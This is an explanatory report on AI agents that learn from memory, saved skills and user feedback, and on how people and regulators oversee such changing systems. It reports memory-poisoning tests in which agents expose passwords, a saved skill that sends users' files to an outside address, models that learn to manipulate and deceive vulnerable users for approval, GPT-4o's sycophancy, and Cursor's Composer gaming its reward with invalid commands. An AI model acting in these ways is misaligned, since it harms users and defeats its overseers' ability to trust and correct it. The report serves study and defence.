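Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar system, SecLaw, whose agents can read files and run commands on a user's computer. Each agent had saved a note about a routine task, and following the note would expose passwords. Adding unrelated records of routine work made agents more likely to expose the passwords in all seven combinations of model and system. No agent flagged the problem. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, but the increase across all seven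 combinations is stronger evidence.

A monitor that checked memories before the office assistants used them caught 97% to 98% of the violations. Judging by its published scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. Software could respond to an alarm by answering again without the suspicious memory, which takes less work than having a person review every alarm.

Stored preferences can also affect the wrong task. An agent that remembers a user's dislike of spending money might choose a cheap, less thorough setting for a medical search. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models on 105 scenarios that they had refined to expose this failure. Such preferences led to worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The paper calls this "drift", although the effect need not grow over time. *Governing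 Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" in something closer to the usual sense, to mean stored knowledge gradually becoming less accurate, for example through repeated summarising.

### Saved skills that repeat harm

An agent can also learn a harmful procedure from one user and repeat it for another. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to send private settings files to an outside address and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, another user asks only for the standard setup, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends out that user's files.

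Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on 25 series of tasks. Each series had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the library of saved skills carried over between tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Malicious tasks are surely much rarer in ordinary use, and all the agents used the same language model. The experiment therefore shows how the harm spreads but not how common it is.

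Learning made agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. This supports the warning in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) that showing an agent can reuse what it has learned does not prove the change is safe. A company that compared learning methods only by how many tasks agents completed could easily choose a dangerous one.

Mao and colleagues' method reduced the harm by checking each skill when the agent writes it and tracking what happens when later tasks use it. The method can delete or narrow unsafe steps but cannot add text. In tests with OpenClaw, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A second version accepts a repair only after replaying some harmless tasks, much as the hospital robot's repair loop checks new settings with a slower model. This version reduced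 harm by 16 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

### Learning from users' approval

User approval is a convenient goal for adaptation because every conversation can supply data about it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on the reactions of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a test that averaged results across all users would barely detect the change.

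About five months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Developers ran the feedback loop behind the update, training, testing and releasing it themselves, so the model was not adapting autonomously. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that loop failed.

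The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal can reward flattery. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The checks before release also failed to catch the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

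OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same thumbs ratings used to train the update, so the trial was a poor way to discover that those ratings rewarded the wrong behaviour. The expert testers had provided a more independent check. Trials can also be too short to show how a user's relationship with a chatbot develops. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

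By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results look good, to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to announce even subtle updates. These measures improve the checks on the loop, but developers can still reward flattery if they give users' ratings too much weight.

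Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with users, and can do so several times a day. Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which the model exploited its reward. At first, the training software discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail and avoided the negative reward. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

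Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users want their work done and will complain. That is plausible for failures users can see, but a programmer may keep code with a security flaw they haven't noticed, and the loop would then count it as a success. In a live comparison for an earlier version, Composer 1.5, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Both results are favorable for Cursor, but neither measure would detect a flaw that users miss.

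### What agents gain by adapting

An agent that never changes repeats the same mistakes, asks for the same information and relies on facts that are no longer true. An agent with memory can also rely on outdated facts if its memory isn't updated. One of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' assistants used an old postcode from its memory although the current email contained a correction. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, long-term accuracy in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the 2026 memory system, and factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. These tests measure usefulness rather than safety.

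Learning from users can also make software less intrusive. Cursor trained the model behind Tab, its code-suggestion feature, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison to measure how much an agent can gain from its own experience. They gave a small language model 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software project or correcting queries to one database. They scored its attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

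| What the agent could change | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only, trained on rewards | 37.0% |
| Context only, with past attempts carried over | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

In the best results for each approach, most of the gain came from adding past attempts to the context, where people can read and delete them. Changing the weights as well added only 2.2 percentage points. Another training method, used alone, reduced average success to 27.1%.

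Agents with past attempts in their context also took shortcuts. They looked up less information and finished sooner, but on the database tasks they increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. Adding reward-based training restored many of these checks. In one task, the agent had to divide an electricity bill among roommates and request their shares. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with past experience alone and in all 16 with both kinds of adaptation. With both, it also inspected its payment requests more often before finishing. Reward-based training can therefore correct some of the carelessness that past experience causes, if the reward depends on a correct result.

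*Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights could learn from the feedback that ordinary work produces, and that their stored lessons also helped other models. A company could therefore replace its language model and keep what its agents had learned, but it would have to check those lessons first, because a harmful skill might transfer just as easily.

Long series of professional tasks remain difficult for AI agents, even with memory and feedback. *Continual Learning Exam* sets 120 series of five assignments, in which an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with its Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, although it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. Its weights were frozen, so it could learn only by storing information. An agent that fails the first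 assignment cannot apply what it learned to the other four, so a low score may reflect weak professional skills as much as poor learning.

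## Whether people can oversee a system that changes itself

An agent that learns from its work can save a harmful lesson as easily as a useful one. The usual safeguard, which European law requires for high-risk AI, is a person who watches the system and can step in. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) names four conditions this person must meet. Causal power means their actions can change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means they know enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Self-control means they can decide on an action and carry it out, which a severe lack of sleep may prevent. Fitting intentions means they want to reduce the risk.

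Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control. On this view, a company can't make someone responsible by seating them in front of a broken stop button, because the button gives them no causal power even if they believe it works. Overseers seem to sense when they lack real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

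Self-adaptation weakens an overseer's causal power because the system acts and changes faster than people can review it. If an agent answers 60 emails an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes the whole hour and the agent saves no time. Reviewing only overall patterns is quicker, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that some harms become visible only after many small actions have added up. Corrections may not last either, because after an overseer deletes a bad note, the agent can write it again from the same emails that night.

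An overseer's knowledge of the system also goes out of date, as it did for the doctor whose rule about elderly patients failed after an update. Overseers can also stop paying attention after a long period without bad consequences, which Sterz and colleagues call "learned carelessness".

### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators the hardest problems while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. Operators therefore become less prepared for failures as machines become more capable. Sterz and colleagues note the related irony that companies often introduce an AI system because it should outperform human experts, and then appoint those experts to check it.

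A system that learns from its failures can become harder to oversee. Once it learns to handle one kind of failure, its operator no longer sees that kind, and the remaining failures are rarer and less familiar. Doing the task by hand every week would keep the operator skilled at it, but it wouldn't teach her what the latest version of the system gets wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to current AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval so often that users stop looking at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not tested. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, developers count the approval as a success, and training makes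 the next version better at writing plans that tired users approve. Cursor already retrains its Composer model on users' reactions within hours, so such a loop could repeat quickly.

Critics reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

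The paper's evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. A study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but this doesn't show that they would supervise an agent badly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is more relevant. It draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

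These developers rarely watched their agents at work. They set limits beforehand, planned the task together with the agent, and reviewed the finished code. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Whenever they asked for a repair, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. They could leave the agents unwatched partly because they gave them small tasks, whereas an agent working alone for hours would have a larger one. The interviews describe habits and cannot show whether anyone's skill had declined.

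### Loss of skill among doctors

The strongest measurement that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced such software and some afterwards. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, because something other than the software may have changed between the two periods.

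A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
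|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before. The trial could still have missed a modest decline, because its margin of error for experienced doctors extends down to a rate of about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and years of daily use might have a larger effect than a few months. This trial and the study by Budzyń and colleagues disagree even though Yuichi Mori worked on both. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study of the same question, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring.

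Loss of skill is therefore a real possibility, but the colonoscopy studies do not support "oversight degrades the overseer" as a general law. They do measure a skill that matters for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will also catch fewer of those that the software misses.

### Whether human review improves decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, with three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues among the evidence that overseers can miss errors or fail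 to intervene effectively.

Later medical trials had mixed results. Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. But in a trial with written cases, doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had training in AI literacy.

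The screening trial shows that AI can help people, but this doesn't mean people can help AI. In the GPT-4 trial, the doctors evidently rejected or overlooked much good advice. If a hospital had relied on them to correct the model, it would have got worse answers than the model gave alone, at least on those cases.

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often they overturn good decisions as well as how often they catch bad ones. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *o* the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *h* how many times worse a missed error is than a wrongly overturned decision. Review reduces harm when

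*c* × *e* × *h* > *o* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the system's errors, and overturning a right decision is as bad as missing an error. If the system is wrong 8% of the time, the reviewer helps only if they overturn fewer than 4.3% of its right decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to 0.5%, which few people could meet. But if missing an error is 20 times as bad as overturning a right decision, the limit rises to about 10%. The same reviewer may therefore help with dangerous decisions and do harm on routine ones. Each adaptation can change both *e* and *c*, so a review process that helped last month may not help now.

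Reviewers do badly when they have to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

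Software can also choose which cases people decide. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, a classifier produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. This made joint decisions more accurate in certain tasks. The probability comes from past data, so developers have to recalculate the sets when the classifier adapts.

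Mitchell and colleagues suggest further ways to keep reviewers alert, such as having them record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether they notice. If the agent changes itself, someone has to keep the planted errors up to date, or they will test whether reviewers catch mistakes the agent no longer makes.

### One agent at four points of oversight

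People can oversee a self-changing system by setting limits on how it adapts, approving lasting changes, intervening while it runs, and auditing or reversing changes afterwards. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Suppose it also learns and, after she turns down six journalists in a row, drafts a standing rule to decline all interview requests without asking her.

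Before the agent starts work, she sets its limits. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda, made up of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to her. If the agent learns, the agenda also has to cover what it may change. She might let it learn her preferred meeting times, but forbid it from changing who can see unpublished results or when it must consult her. To set these limits, she needs a list from its developer of everything the agent can change, and she needs to know which actions can't be undone. Someone also has to enforce the limits outside the agent's own notes, or the agent could rewrite them.

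The rule about journalists is a lasting change, so the software holds it until she approves it. Besides the rule's wording, she needs to see the six refusals behind it and the past messages it would have handled differently, such as a request from a science magazine that she accepted last year. She also needs to know how to undo it. She can manage a few such decisions a week, but not dozens of emails an hour. However, the software can only hold changes that it recognises as changes. With six refusals in its memory, the agent might turn journalists away without any written rule.

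Suppose she approves the rule, and a month later a journalist writes to the group about a possible error in one of its papers. If she has set a condition for such allegations, the agent stops and alerts her. She needs to see the message, the proposed reply, the rule behind it and the time left to answer. If she doesn't respond, the agent should hold the reply. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer must receive the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have both the authority and a practical way to act. Redirecting an agent midway may not work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

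The group leader never sees the requests that the agent declines without asking her, so she can't audit the rule well. A colleague who gains nothing from the agent could check a random sample of these refusals every month. The colleague needs to see the messages themselves, because an agent's summary may leave out its failures. They also need a record of which rules were in force when the agent sent each message. Restoring the old rules would prevent further refusals but wouldn't recall the ones already sent, so the colleague also needs to know who received them.

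Baum and colleagues offer a test, borrowed from philosophical work on human control, that would help the auditor. A system tracks a person's reasons if it would behave differently if those reasons changed. If the group leader now wants publicity for a new project but the agent keeps declining interviews, the agent no longer tracks her reasons, even though it is following a rule she approved. Their account is philosophical, with no experiment supporting it, and they acknowledge that limits set in advance can create an illusion of control.

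### A person, a monitor or an institution

The case for having a person approve consequential changes is that one bad rule affects every later email, and the person who approved it can be held responsible for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend explicit checks before consequential actions, and limits that save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Human approval works only while requests for it stay rare. Even then, twenty changes that each look harmless may add up to an agent that nobody would have approved as a whole.

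Others would rely on automated monitors, which can check every action without getting tired, and keep people on the loop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, accept this for routine checks that someone has validated, but want people to authorise and revise the system's goals. They prove that a monitor that reads only the system's record cannot always detect whether the system has departed from its goal. Two situations can leave identical records although only one is a departure, and the monitor has to produce the same result for both. The correspondence agent's log will list a declined interview as "low priority" whether or not its owner changed her mind yesterday, and a second monitor reading the same log would not help. The proof shows that monitors need an outside source, and her calendar could supply the missing information here, so it remains open whether a person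 has to check each action.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least *p* to the power of *L*. To keep this at or above a target τ, the longest run between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* = 0.99 and a target of 0.9, the agent can take 10 steps between checks. If a lasting change lowers *p* to 0.95, the same schedule guarantees only about 60%, so the agent needs a check every two steps to meet the target. Operators should therefore return to frequent checks after each lasting change until they have measured *p* again.

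A third group thinks institutions matter more than the individual overseer. Sterz and colleagues summarise the work of Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents and argued that policies should not rely on people to oversee a system without evidence that they can. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects one report. In the systemic layer, developers watch results across many patients and retrain the software. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces rules and contracts. Several researchers, including Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, worked on this framework and on the papers by Sterz and colleagues and by Baum and colleagues, so the three do not support one another independently.

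Each layer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes, much like the MAPE-K loop it oversees. Oversight has to keep pace with the system. If an agent revises its memory every night and a committee reviews it once a month, the committee may be discussing a version 30 revisions old. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The exercise shows that the framework can expose gaps on paper, but not that it reduces harm.

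Banks (2026) argues in the opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. Professionals may consult their colleagues less when software sounds certain, and so lose a source of the expertise that oversight requires. Someone outside the organisation, such as a journalist who receives an odd refusal, may also know something that the agent's log does not contain.

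Institutions can also use an overseer as a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame may shift from designers and organisations to individuals who had no real means of preventing a failure. Green's demand for evidence would guard against this, but after each lasting change to the software, a hospital would have to test whether its radiologists still catch the software's errors. If it can't test that often, it has to slow the changes or limit what the software may change.

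## How regulators treat AI that changes after approval

Regulators approve a medical device based on tests of one version. If the device then learns from its patients, doctors may a year later be using a different version that nobody outside the company has examined. Regulators have three main ways to respond.

Regulators can require the developer to freeze the system, so that every change needs a new version and a new check. People then use the same version that was tested, but known faults remain until the next version, and a frozen model can still lose accuracy as its patients change. Regulators can also approve a range of changes in advance, much as engineers fix the range of speeds for the hospital robot. This avoids repeated reviews, but only if the developer can list the changes and test for harmful ones. Alternatively, regulators can monitor the system's results as it changes and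 reassess it when they get worse. This covers changes nobody foresaw, but people may be harmed before the problem shows up in the results.

Aviation regulators mostly require AI systems to stay unchanged after approval. EU law on AI and US law on medical devices allow changes if they were approved in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether to rely more on monitoring for generative AI.

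### Adaptive systems in the EU AI Act

The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires inference but not adaptation. Under Article 3(1), an AI system works with some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. An image classifier that stops learning before deployment is therefore still an AI system. The same recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so self-adaptive software that adds and removes servers under hand-written rules can fall outside the Act.

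Most of the demanding requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as hiring software and many medical devices. Before releasing one, the provider, usually the company that developed it, needs a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. Providers of hiring software can generally do the assessment themselves, but most medical devices that use AI must be assessed by an independent body.

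Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It is doubtful that people manage this in practice, especially when the system's abilities and limits keep changing. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance.

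Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if hiring software ranks graduates of one university too low, the employer hires few of them. The next year's training data then contain few successful employees from that university, and the software ranks its graduates even lower.

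### When a change needs a new assessment

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. A hospital or other organization that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

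Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. The same update can therefore have different legal consequences depending on what the provider wrote down beforehand.

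The high-risk requirements do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

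The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing AI Act requirements. They also allowed the European Commission to limit some of these requirements for a product where other safety law protects people equally well, so the duties on medical devices could still change. Most systems released before the requirements take effect for them are covered only after a significant change in design, which gives companies a reason to leave old systems as they are.

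### Cases the AI Act leaves unsettled

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, analyzes difficult cases in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, but they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

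If a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly change how its accuracy differs between demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

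Another case shows why checking each system separately may not be enough. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth allocates beds, partly based on the third system's output. The first vendor then releases an update that falls within its approved plan and improves accuracy for elderly patients. The same risk estimate now describes a different group of patients, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. This is the same problem as that of the doctor and her updated software, except that the outdated expectation is built into another system. No vendor has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear who should reassess the combination.

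CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. When a modified system must be reassessed, EU product guidance already lets providers skip tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

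### Change plans for American medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get that permission in advance. The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

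FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change in enough detail to be verified. It also states whether the software will make the change automatically, and whether the change will be the same in every copy or differ between hospitals. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and release the update. The manufacturer cannot release an update under the plan if it fails these tests. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

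Users should also be able to find out what has changed. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the FDA may require a label stating that the device has a plan for changes, and update notes that summarise each change and the evidence for it. The update procedures should cover monitoring in ordinary use and returning to an earlier version.

By 2025, only dozens of devices had a plan for future changes, while the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000. An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It shows medical staff how to move the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's classification rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must identify how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and include the measures, pass marks and methods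 for testing smaller changes. Caption Guidance does not learn during a scan. Its plan covers later versions that the manufacturer trains and tests, so a device can have a plan without being self-adaptive.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Change plans work best when a manufacturer can describe a device's inputs and outputs, but generative AI can accept almost any question and answer it in many ways. In August 2026, the FDA therefore published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

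The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease ranks low on independence, while software that adjusts treatment without supervision ranks high. Before approval, the manufacturer would test the finished product's competence, an idea based partly on how doctors qualify. It would start with standard sets of test questions and then check the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside hospital staff without affecting anyone's care. The FDA is considering this approach because the traditional method samples inputs and outputs, and their range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (FDA paper, quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

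A generative AI-enabled medical device could change after approval because its manufacturer modifies it, its model continues to evolve, or another company that supplies the underlying model alters it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before each change. The agency also asks how a manufacturer would detect that its supplier had altered the model. Suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, which manufacturers could then refer to in their applications.

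The most far-reaching question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating the competence tests or having doctors review a sample of cases. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but generative AI may get worse without any distinct change. She doubts that the agency will make this trade, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices even though its guidance allows it.

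Monitoring can also be slow. Suppose a device misses 5% of serious cases and a change raises this to 8%. Reviewers would need to examine about 380 serious cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty. At 50 cases a month, that takes nearly eight months. If the device changes every month, the sample will mix eight versions. A regulator that relies on monitoring would therefore need large samples, infrequent changes or a limit on how much harm the device can do in the meantime.

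### Disagreements in the comments

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all responded to the FDA's request for comment. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments. One dispute is over who is responsible for a device after release. The FDA had asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Developers control the model, but a device that learns locally also depends on each hospital's data, which the developer may not see.

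In an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in use, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting. Device companies preferred the FDA's existing rules to new requirements, Healthcare Dive reported.

The standard of comparison is also in dispute. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, describes the group's argument that the alternative in poor or rural areas may be a wait of several months or no care. For example, a tool that finds 80% of cancers would be worse than a specialist who finds 95%, but better than a six-month wait. But a city hospital could buy the same tool to replace its specialist, so this standard makes sense only if the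 approval also limits where and how people use the device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and suppliers of AI models, fears that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design for the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber also wants to replace general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Task tests are easier to repeat after an update, which is an advantage for devices that change, but they can miss a failure between tasks, such as when a device gathers the right information and then fails to use it.

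The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes any general presumption that patient tools are riskier. It argues that helping a patient prepare for an appointment is far less risky than recommending an immediate change of medication.

### Aviation's line between learned and learning

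The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Developers train learned AI before use and then leave it unchanged, while learning AI continues to change in service. The hospital robot's predictor would count as learned AI as long as nobody retrains it, and as learning AI once the repair loop updates it on the job. The robot changes its speed in both cases, so the FAA's distinction depends on whether the system's way of choosing adaptations changes in service, not on whether the system adapts.

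AI systems that stay fixed after approval fit existing aviation practice, in which a manufacturer shows that a design is safe and seeks approval for later changes. The FAA plans to start with fixed systems and gain experience before it deals with systems that learn in service. Its roadmap sets out a plan for developing methods and does not contain a rule that an applicant can satisfy.

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) machine-learning guidance, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It assumes that developers freeze the model before approval and does not cover learning during operation. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which build on that guidance. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to aircraft directly, but EU aviation rules have to take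 them into account.

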